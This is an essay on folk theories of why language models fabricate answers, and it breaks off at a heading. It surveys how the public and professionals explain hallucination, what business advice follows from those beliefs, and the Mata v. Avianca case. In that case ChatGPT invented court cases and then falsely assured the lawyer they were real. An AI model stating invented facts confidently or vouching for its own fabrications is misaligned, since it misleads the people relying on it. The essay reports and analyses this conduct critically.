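# Folk theories of why language models make things up, and how they misdirect mitigation

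## What a fabricated answer is and how models produce one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce fluent text on almost any subject, and some of what they state with confidence is false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking all three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the initials, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been an acceptable answer.

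Each of these answers is a fabrication, commonly called a hallucination: a plausible falsehood that a language model stated confidently. People who use language models at work often attribute fabrications to a failed lookup, bad data, a poor prompt or the immaturity of the technology. Researchers call such informal explanations folk theories. They matter because each one suggests a remedy, and an organisation that gets the cause wrong may pay for a remedy that does little. Judging these theories requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

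### From next-word prediction to an answer

A language model repeats a single operation. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next word, picks a word in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each computed from the words before it:

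p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the model over a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that actually came next. They minimise the average of −log p(x) over the training texts x. This rewards the model for assigning high probability to what people have written, whether or not it is true, though the model usually learns a good deal of true information in the process.

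Kalai and colleagues illustrate the gap with the lead author's birthday. A date normally follows the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and a pretrained model will have learned this from many other sentences of the same form. If the training text never mentions his birthday, the model has learned the pattern without the fact. The probability spreads over many dates, the program picks one, and the sentence comes out as grammatical and assured as one about Albert Einstein, whose birthday appears many times in the training text and which models seldom get wrong. The same process produces both the true answer and the false one, without consulting a record of facts that could return "not found" when a date is missing.

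Repeating a question shows how much fabricated answers vary. The 2025 preprint of the same work, *Why language models hallucinate*, reports a test in which an open-source model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. OpenAI's post of the same name describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

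A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, human ratings of its answers and automatic rewards, such as a point for each mathematics problem it solves. This shifts the model's probabilities and can make "I don't know" the likely continuation where it would once have invented a date. Kalai and colleagues accept that such methods have reduced fabrication substantially. But the model still writes word by word, and it still fabricates. The three chatbots that failed on PGGB had all gone through post-training, and DeepSeek was running in a mode that writes out its reasoning first. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons why the problem persists. They prove that pretraining yields some false answers even from error-free text, and they review popular tests and find that most give no credit for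 admitting ignorance.

Many products add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. These passages become part of the text the model is continuing, so words that agree with them become more probable. The model still generates the answer one word at a time.

In their research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) divide a model's development and use into six stages: data collection, model design, pretraining, fine-tuning (roughly, post-training), evaluation, and inference (when the model is used). They find contributing causes at every stage. Someone who blames bad data or a bad prompt is therefore blaming a single stage, which may be the right one in a given case but is unlikely to be the full explanation.

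### Errors that are not fabrications

Chatbots also give wrong answers that nobody should call fabricated, and the distinction has practical weight because the remedies differ.

A model may repeat a falsehood that a person wrote. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees that power computers. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, treats this as a hallucination, although a person invented the bees. A better source would have prevented the error, whether the bad one was in the training text or among the search results. By contrast, a chatbot can produce "Perfect Guard Group Buy" even if no one has written a joke page about PGGB.

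A model may also misreport a document the user supplied. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a passage saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and disrupts ocean ecosystems. When asked what harm plastic pollution does, the model answers that it disrupts recycling efforts in cities. The correct answer was in the prompt, and anyone with the passage can catch the mistake by reading it.

Models also give wrong answers because of bad reasoning. One of the survey's examples is a model that gives 50 as the value of 5 + 5 × 5, when the correct value is 30. Kalai and colleagues add mistakes in counting letters, such as the claim that the word "cat" contains one G. They attribute these mistakes to the way models represent text as tokens, which makes letters harder to count. Neither kind of mistake comes from a missing fact, because the question contains everything needed to answer it.

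These categories of error overlap. A chatbot that summarises a contract and adds a clause the contract lacks has both misreported a document and fabricated something. Researchers also often distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source does not contain. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be accurate, but it counts as an extrinsic hallucination because the reference text does not include it. Kalai and colleagues avoid such problems by dividing all plausible responses into valid ones and errors, without sorting the errors further. This is convenient for a proof but less helpful to a manager who has to choose a remedy.

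### Right, wrong and unanswered

An abstention is a response that gives no answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more information. Every response to a factual question is then correct, wrong or an abstention. A model's accuracy, error rate and abstention rate are the shares of all questions that get each kind of response, so they add up to 100%.

Suppose that a chatbot faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 15 wrongly, and abstains on 25. Its accuracy is 60% and its error rate 15%. A rival answers the same 60 correctly and guesses wrongly at the other 40. Its accuracy is also 60%, but its users meet a false answer more than twice as often. Anyone who compares the two by accuracy alone will see no difference between them. (Some people divide errors by answers given instead of by questions asked. The first chatbot's figure is then 15 out of 75, or 20%, and it is easy to confuse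 with the error rate.)

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's analogy of a weather forecaster. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid set a much stricter requirement. It should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every number the forecaster uses.

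A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning meets even the strict requirement for calibration, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, a language model without information about someone's birthday can be calibrated by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. But the user sees only one date, stated confidently, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

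Calibration is also a poor measure of fabrication when a model states its confidence in words. A model that answers every question falsely and reports 0% confidence each time has zero calibration error, as Kalai and colleagues point out, yet it fabricates constantly. A model that answers everything correctly but always reports 0% confidence would get the worst possible calibration score without fabricating anything. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are safe to use, unless the stated confidence is used, for instance, to withhold doubtful answers.

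### The dispute over "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" came to language models from image processing, where researchers in 2000 used it, without any negative sense, for generating new pixels to sharpen a picture. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to a language model that generated nonexistent web addresses, and the release of ChatGPT made the word widely known.

By 2024, researchers often used the term "hallucination" without defining it. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) examined 103 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. Of these, 87 tried to measure hallucination but only 44 defined it, and the full set used 31 different frameworks. The study also surveyed 171 practitioners, about three quarters of them academics. Some 54% preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative.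 About 40% of the rest, or just under a fifth of the whole sample, proposed "fabrication". One of them objected that "hallucination" makes a program sound like a human being with senses. Another respondent preferred "confabulation", the psychologists' word for a false memory without deceit, because "fabrication" suggests intent. It can in everyday use, but as a technical term "fabrication" describes only the output.

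### Folk theories, and why a wrong one can be useful

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, used the term "folk theory" for an explanation that a social group shares and that people pick up from everyday experience or from each other. He called these explanations theories because people apply them to many similar situations, make predictions with them and act on them. His example was the household thermostat, a switch that turns the furnace on below the chosen temperature and off above it. Many of the people he interviewed thought of it as a valve, like a gas pedal, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. From his interviews and two small surveys by others, he estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of this view.

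The valve theory is wrong about how a thermostat works, but it leads to some sensible behaviour. People who hold it expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, so they turn the heating down at night, which does save energy. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who thought of the thermostat as a switch, insisted that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever they had saved overnight. He had the better theory of the device but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The valve theory also has drawbacks, including constant fiddling with the dial and wasted fuel whenever somebody forgets to turn it back down.

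A commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *Folk theories can be useful*, objected that Kempton proves less than he seems to. Someone who understands the switch can also turn the heating down at night, and a believer in the valve could make the husband's mistake about the morning. The objection is logically sound, and Kempton's evidence on this point is a handful of interviews. That leaves the modest claim that a false explanation can lead to a good action. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader make the same claim about home computer users, whose technically incorrect ideas about security sometimes lead to good decisions.

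Researchers who study social media later used the concept of folk theories to describe how people make sense of the algorithms that choose what they see. They have not settled on a definition. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) presents four, which agree that the knowledge is informal but differ on matters such as whether it has to be about causes. Beliefs about causes matter most for fabrication, because people choose a remedy based on what they think the cause is. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues), which draws on interviews with 28 users, found that people assemble their theories from several sources and differ in how readily they revise them. The paper treats a theory as good enough for its holder if it helps with the holder's goals, whether or not it is correct.

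Complexity alone does not prevent people from understanding a system well enough to use it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) note that nobody needs to understand a refrigerator's thermodynamics to set its controls. Users do need to be able to predict what will happen if they change something. The researchers showed 1,250 people feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People predicted well, even for algorithms built on language models, when the ranking followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would have. When any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to chance.

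The same standard applies to beliefs about fabrication. A user who thinks that ChatGPT found PGGB in a poor source is wrong about the mechanism, but may well check the answer elsewhere, which is the right response. The same belief could persuade an employer to spend money on cleaner data, which will not supply an answer that the data never contained.

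## What people say causes fabrication

Few researchers have asked people why chatbots make errors. Surveys usually measure how often people notice the errors or how far they trust the answers. The direct evidence comes from three small studies, which drew on 63 engineering students, 75 medical and data professionals, and 29 interviews with engineers and users. A national poll also covers what Americans think a chatbot does when it answers a question, and articles for business readers show which causes and remedies managers hear about.

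### What the public thinks a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI, weighting the sample to match the population. They published the full dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalyses. The pollsters asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most common answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct answer, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Another 21% chose a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

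Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. A fluent, specific reply looks the same whether a program found it or composed it, which makes this result less surprising. The lookup belief also fits what some respondents thought about training. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly said that it read huge amounts of text, but 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions, which would have given a chatbot answers to look up.

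The poll is good evidence that the lookup picture is common, but weaker evidence about how people explain a false answer, because the pollsters asked about answers in general. Someone who imagines a database could blame a fabrication on a missing entry, a wrong entry or a misunderstood question, and each calls for a different remedy. The four shares also add up to 100%, which suggests that people with no opinion had to pick something. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people lack a clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and fall back on words like "thinking" and "reading". Some of those polled may have chosen "database" only because it was the closest option.

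The poll does not establish Mishra's other conclusion, that half the public does not know AI can make things up, because it tested knowledge of a piece of jargon. The pollsters asked what "hallucination" means in the context of AI, and 51% knew. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. Three months earlier, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, had surveyed 1,503 American adults in plain language. About 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check its output at least some of the time. Many Americans therefore know that chatbots invent things but don't know the technical term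 or the mechanism.

### How engineering students explain it

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) gave 63 senior computer engineering students at one university an online questionnaire in autumn 2025. In three open questions, they asked students to describe a hallucination they had seen, explain how they identify one, and say whether they knew why language models hallucinate. On the last question, 52 students offered an explanation, though nine of them said they were unsure. Five wrote that they did not know, and six left it blank. One researcher labelled each comment by its content, and the other checked the labels and agreed with about 93% of them.

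Shoufan and Esmaeil find four mental models in the answers:

- **Search engine.** The AI looks for stored information and makes something up when it finds none. One student wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data that they learned".
- **Pattern prediction.** The AI picks likely next words from statistical patterns, whether or not the result is true.
- **Lack of understanding.** The AI has no grasp of what it writes. In one student's words, language models hallucinate "because they cant think".
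- **Poor prompting.** The user's request was ambiguous, incomplete or badly structured, and the AI filled in the rest.

The paper does not report how many students held each model, and it is inconsistent about how common the search-engine model was. The abstract attributes it to "many" students, while the results section attributes it to "some". The results section also reports that most students attributed hallucination to the way AI generates text. Over 40% of the comments on text generation mentioned its probabilistic nature. On this evidence, most of the students had the basic mechanism right.

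Several students also noticed that chatbots rarely decline to answer. One guessed that "it doesn't know and it has to give an answer". Another had "never seen GPT tell me that they don't have an answer" and concluded that it answers for the sake of answering. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a model can also respond with "I don't know". But these students had noticed a gap in the search-engine model, since an empty search explains why a chatbot lacks the answer but not why it gives one anyway. Kalai and colleagues' finding that most popular tests give no credit for admitting ignorance bears on that question.

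Twenty comments blamed the training data. Ten cited gaps, eight cited errors and two cited bias. Gaps and errors describe different failures. One student thought that people keep "repeating the wrong thing again and again" until ChatGPT believes it, which describes a model copying a human falsehood, as in the case of the microscopic bees. Another wrote that models lacking data on a topic "try to fill in the gaps by guessing", which fairly describes what happens with an unrecorded birthday. Cleaning the data might help with copied falsehoods, but it would not supply the missing birthday.

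The students also used "hallucination" for much more than fabrication. Of 87 comments describing what went wrong, nearly a quarter were about incorrect or non-existent sources, but 14% were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. Others described a model that ignored an attached file or got stuck in loops while debugging. A vague prompt can plausibly cause a vague answer, so students who blame the prompt may be correctly explaining the error they have in mind, even if their explanation doesn't apply to invented citations.

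These results may not generalise, because the students were close to graduating in computer engineering and could consult anything they liked while answering. One mentioned doing "some research" first, and Shoufan and Esmaeil acknowledge that others may have used AI. The correct explanations therefore show what students were prepared to submit under their own names, which may differ from what they assume when a chatbot gives them a reference.

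People with less technical knowledge may also believe that the model is acting on its own, a theory that hardly appears in this sample. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on reactions to nonsensical output. Novices interpreted the nonsense this way and found it uncanny, while people with a computer science background or long experience of language models took it for an error and carried on.

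### What professionals say

For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked 75 people who use language models at work what causes hallucinations. The survey ran between September and December 2024, and respondents included 29 medical researchers, 23 physicians and 15 data scientists or analysts. Most had a doctorate or a medical degree, and 40 used AI tools daily. Insufficient training data and biased training data each received 31 mentions, limitations in the model's architecture 30, lack of real-world context 26, overconfidence 24 and inadequate transparency 14.

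Data was the most cited cause, but only by a small margin. The 160 mentions average about two per respondent, so many of these professionals evidently held several theories at once. The categories also differ in kind. "Insufficient data" could explain why a model lacks a fact, whereas "overconfidence" describes the fabricated answer more than it explains it. Because Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading medical content from a model, a respondent might have been thinking of an outdated guideline or a misread chart.

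Liu and Lin, writing in *Online Information Review*, interviewed 29 engineers and users of language models in depth. The engineers regarded hallucinations as normal at an early stage of a technology's development. Users' tolerance depended on the context, and Liu and Lin sort their responses into total resistance, compromise and concession, and proactive adaptation. The study shows that some engineers see hallucinations as an early-stage problem, but 29 interviews across two groups cannot show how common that view is.

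An engineer's opinion can be a folk theory. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that "folk" describes the type of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, and that the same researcher can hold both informal and technical accounts. The early-stage view fits this description. It names no mechanism but implies that fabrication will fade as the technology matures. A few of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students had observed that newer models hallucinate less, which seems to support this view.

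Surveys of managers and IT staff are larger but mostly cover topics other than what causes fabrication. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports on a 2026 survey of 1,500 IT professionals in six countries by the software company Ivanti. Some 68% had personally seen hallucinations that could have affected operations, and 16% reported cases in which the errors reached live systems. When asked about the biggest obstacle to deploying AI, 27% named governance, security or compliance, the most common answer, and 14% named data. Those who named data were not necessarily blaming it for fabrication, since poor data can delay a project in many other ways.

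*Why Don't Data Leaders Trust AI?* presents insightsoftware's 2026 survey of 114 data and analytics leaders. A third were concerned about hallucinations, and 26% had already seen negative consequences. The reported questions cover trust and the barriers to it, and the explanation of why models make things up comes from the company, not the respondents.

### The advice that business readers get

Articles for business readers are poor sources on how fabrication happens, but they spread beliefs about its causes along with remedies. Several come from companies that sell one of the remedies.

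In *What are AI hallucinations?*, a 2024 explainer for the analytics company SAS, Hamill writes that there is no single cause but calls "input bias" a leading one, meaning that a model will reproduce the flaws in its training data. She also lists vague prompts, models too complex to cope with new data and models too simple to detect patterns. Her main remedy is large, diverse, balanced, high-quality training data, supported by human feedback and fact-checking. She also correctly explains that language models predict likely answers, and compares a model to a trash compactor that loses the finer points of whatever goes in. This comparison explains a wrong birthday better than biased data does, but it doesn't influence her choice of remedy. Hamill also hints at the immaturity theory when she writes that models cannot be fully accurate all the time, "at least not yet".

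*AI hallucinations*, by Gürdeniz and Golbin Blumenfeld of the consulting firm PwC, lists four situations that make fabrication more likely: a vague prompt, poor training data, poor company data and a task that does not suit the tool. It contrasts a bare request for "HR guidance on diversity in recruitment" with one for a complete list of the company's current policies on a specific kind of hire. Its remedies include prompt templates, staff training, retrieval from an approved knowledge base, careful selection of tasks and human review.

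Much of this advice would still help even if the causes given were wrong. A reviewer who checks figures against the accounts will catch a false one whether it came from a vague prompt or a gap in the training data. Unlike the engineers in Liu and Lin's interviews, Gürdeniz and Golbin Blumenfeld do not expect hallucinations to go away. They expect new kinds to appear as people give AI new tasks.

Other accounts focus almost entirely on data. In *Poor data has become enterprise AI's weakest link*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, Andriy Terlyha of the technology company Intellias argues that the quality of a company's data increasingly matters more than the sophistication of the model. He recommends clear ownership of data, consistent standards and dependable pipelines (the systems that move data from where a company collects it to where it uses it). This is sensible advice for the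 problem he addresses, which is AI projects that disappoint when they leave the pilot stage and run into duplicated records and conflicting definitions.

The same advice becomes a problem when a writer applies it to fabrication in general. *AI Hallucinations Surge as Data Quality Falters* (Blake, 2026), an article for the trade site Auton AI News, opens with a test of factual questions about people, on which OpenAI's o4-mini model hallucinated 48% of the time, against 16% for the older o1. Blake also cites research suggesting that training models to reason harder could increase hallucination, and concludes that companies should intervene in their data pipelines and not in the model. But the comparison kept the test the same and changed the model, so it is evidence that the choice of model matters. Blake's stronger argument is that a company's chatbot may give a confident wrong answer if the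 documents it searches are stale or contradict each other. Better documents would help with that, but it is a separate problem from the one in the test.

insightsoftware makes a subtler version of the same move. Its article states that an AI system that doesn't know will produce a response instead of admitting that it lacks information. It then asks why, and answers that without a live data connection the model "must guess". A missing connection does explain why a model cannot know last week's sales. It does not explain why the model offers a figure instead of saying that it has no access to the sales records. The article ends by recommending the company's own product, which connects AI to enterprise data. Such a connection may well be useful, but it addresses only the first half of the problem as the article itself describes it. Neither insightsoftware nor Hamill, Blake or the two PwC writers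 suggest setting up a system so that it can decline to answer.

### From a belief to a remedy

A belief about causes does practical harm only if people act on it, and there is the least evidence on whether they do. None of these studies examines whether people's explanations affect the remedies they choose. Shoufan and Esmaeil asked the same students how they detect hallucinations and why hallucinations occur, but they report the two sets of answers separately. One student did connect them, writing that if a repeated question gets a different answer each time, the model is probably guessing. The published results do not show whether students who pictured the model as a database checked less or checked differently.

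Kim and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that people choose remedies that match the causes they believe in. Respondents named training data most often as a cause, but the safeguards they suggested most often were manual cross-checking (10 mentions) and human supervision (8). Confidence indicators and improvements to the model's architecture and training had 5 each. Better data was not a separate category. The numbers are tiny, and an obvious explanation is that a physician can check an answer but cannot change what a developer trained the model on. An executive with a budget for data cleaning might be able to act on the belief that data is the cause.

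These beliefs may also affect everyday use. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites focus-group research in which laypeople's theories of chatbots shaped how they interacted with them. SMACNA's *January AI Reality Check* (2026), a notice from an American association of sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, warns members that believing a model looks up stored answers makes a short prompt seem good enough, because a few keywords should find the answer. The warning is plausible, but the association inferred this effect and did not measure it.

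The table below lists the main beliefs and the remedy each one implies. Some of the remedies come from the business articles, and the others are inferences from the beliefs.

| Belief about the cause | Where it appears | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| The model looked for the answer and did not find it | Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students; related to the database answer in the Searchlight poll | Give the model better sources to search, or ask it where it found the answer |
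| The data contains errors or bias | Students; professionals in Kim and colleagues; Hamill | Clean and balance the data |
| The data has gaps | Students; professionals in Kim and colleagues; insightsoftware | Add data, or connect the model to company records |
| The prompt was poor | Some students; Hamill; Gürdeniz and Golbin Blumenfeld | Write more detailed prompts, use templates and train staff |
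| The technology is still young | Engineers interviewed by Liu and Lin; a hint in Hamill | Wait, or switch to a newer model |
| The model predicts words without understanding or checking them | Many students; related to the word-prediction answer in the Searchlight poll | Check every answer that matters against an independent source |
| The model answers because it has to | Several students; insightsoftware, in passing | Make "I don't know" an acceptable answer, in training and in use |

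## The lawyers who took ChatGPT for a search engine

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had to explain under oath why he had relied on cases that ChatGPT invented. His testimony is an unusually detailed record of the lookup belief. His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. He cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, according to *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion sanctioning him.

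### What he asked and what he got

Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts. His firm's account with Fastcase, a legal research service, gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT, but had heard of it from the press and his family, and he assumed it "was like a super search engine". (The Searchlight poll later found that many Americans share a similar picture.)

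Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", where "tolled" means paused. It produced general statements about the law but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. "The chatbot complied by making them up," Castel writes. A legal database could have returned nothing, which would have warned Schwartz that his argument lacked support. A language model tends to produce more cases when asked for them, because they are the most likely continuation of the request.

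ChatGPT invented six cases: *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, *Estate of Durden v. KLM* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. *Varghese* had a docket number, a page reference in the *Federal Reporter* (the published volumes of federal appeals decisions) and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. The docket number and page reference belonged to other cases. The text begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It cites other decisions that do not exist, and *Petersen* cites itself as precedent. ChatGPT had reproduced the form of a court opinion without any facts behind it, just as models produce dates for unrecorded birthdays.

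Castel calls the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thinks the opening passages alone would have shown that the case was fake. But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style, without looking at any of the cases it cited.

### How the belief survived the warnings

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that he thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere." He supposed that the decision might be unpublished, that someone might have appealed it, or that it might be difficult to access. This would be reasonable if ChatGPT were a search engine, because a citation would then prove that a record exists, and failing to find it elsewhere would only show that the other database is incomplete. Schwartz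 had looked up *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, although it is unclear from his testimony whether he did so before the first filing or only before the second. He had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may have made the rest look more credible.

When the court demanded copies, Schwartz compiled what ChatGPT had given him and drafted an affidavit for LoDuca to sign. It stated that the texts might be incomplete and that they contained "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. In May, Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not face sanctions. Schwartz said he then realised there must be "a major flaw with the search aspects of the ChatGPT program". He no longer trusted the results but still thought of the program as a search engine.

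Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. Someone who pictures a search engine could take this for a second search that confirmed the first. But ChatGPT had generated the reassurance in the same way as the citations, so it added no independent evidence. (Whether a model can ever judge its own answers usefully is a separate question.)

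Schwartz himself was probably not reassured. His first affidavit presented the exchange as an assurance that had misled him. Two weeks later he declared that he had asked only after the May order, when he already "highly suspected" that the case was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz also had a strong motive to plead an honest misunderstanding, because a judge who raises sanctions on his own initiative must find bad faith to impose them. The belief that ChatGPT was a search engine explains the first filing well but the second much less well, because by then Schwartz knew that neither his opponents nor the court could find the cases, and he kept quiet about his own failed search.

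Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April. On 22 June 2023 he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He saw no point in ordering training because the firm had already arranged some. The firm had also expanded its Fastcase subscription, which let its lawyers search for federal cases in a real database.

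### More than 2,000 cases later

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use remained an allegation. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the count at 2,334 in late November 2026. An entry does not necessarily mean that the court imposed a sanction. The share of AI-assisted filings that go wrong can't be calculated from the total, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are.

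Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. The legal-data company Vaquill downloaded the entries on 12 October 2026 and counted 885 American cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Lawyers accounted for 4 cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Many evidently still made it, but lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the publicity may have prevented some cases.

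The quarterly totals have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin told Robert that he largely credits better models and tools for the decline. He also thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

One of the 2026 filings came from Sullivan & Cromwell, among the most prominent firms on Wall Street. On 18 April the firm wrote to a bankruptcy judge to apologise for an emergency motion in the Prince Global Holdings case, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026). Opposing counsel had found fabricated or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities in the motion. Lindrea, in *US Law Firm Apologizes After AI Hallucinations Made It To Legal Filing*, puts the total number of errors at around 40.

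The errors reached the judge even though the firm had already tried to teach its lawyers not to trust AI output. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm's lawyers get access to AI tools only after completing two training modules, which warn about fabricated citations and instruct them to "trust nothing and verify everything". If the person who used the tool had followed the firm's rules, that person knew that AI tools can fabricate citations, which Schwartz said he did not know.

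### What the courts have tried

Some judges require people to disclose their use of AI. After a litigant cited false authority in 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required him to certify whether he had used generative AI. A magistrate in the same court chose a similar requirement over sanctions for a plaintiff without a lawyer, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Judges can use disclosures to decide which filings to read with suspicion, but disclosure does not correct the belief that ChatGPT looks up its answers. Schwartz could have truthfully disclosed that he used ChatGPT while still thinking that it searched for cases.

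A disclosure rule also relies on people knowing that they have used AI and admitting it. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who finds a reference this way has used a search engine, and might not think of the answer on the results page as a chatbot's.

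Other rules cover the citations rather than the tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This doesn't correct the belief that ChatGPT is a search engine either, but it makes the belief much less dangerous, because a lawyer who looks up every case will discover the fakes. The legal duty is not new, since a signature under Rule 11 of the federal rules already certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law after a reasonable inquiry. LoDuca signed his filing under penalty of perjury without reading a single case, so requiring another signature may not achieve much by itself. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule but didn't adopt it, Vaquill reports, while the Ninth Circuit imposed certification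 for two years on one firm that it had sanctioned.

Fines punish lawyers for the false citations that result, and the amounts vary widely. Across 158 cases involving American lawyers and a stated dollar amount, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, counting awards of legal fees as well as penalties. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions and also made the lawyer pay those who had uncovered the false citations. The federal judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) let another lawyer off with a warning, and contrasted his conduct with that of Schwartz, who had known that he could not find a case and said nothing. Such decisions give lawyers a good reason to be candid once caught, but people learn how a chatbot works from them only indirectly, through the publicity.

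Training is the only response that addresses the belief itself, and a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, shows how it can fail. In a July 2026 order, Vice Chancellor Lori Will describes a brief with fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. When the other side complained, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He had attributed the original oversight to a paralegal's review, and Will replied that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to verify.

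According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the AI search tool he used on the brief. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's training on AI ethics. Will fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because of its safeguards. She considered more classes redundant because he already helped lead the firm's training.

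This case and Sullivan & Cromwell's show that a lawyer can know about fabrication and still file without opening the cases. A training course therefore can't replace a step in an employer's workflow that requires somebody to open the source. The two cases don't prove that training is useless, because the fake citations that trained lawyers catch never reach a database.

### How often people check

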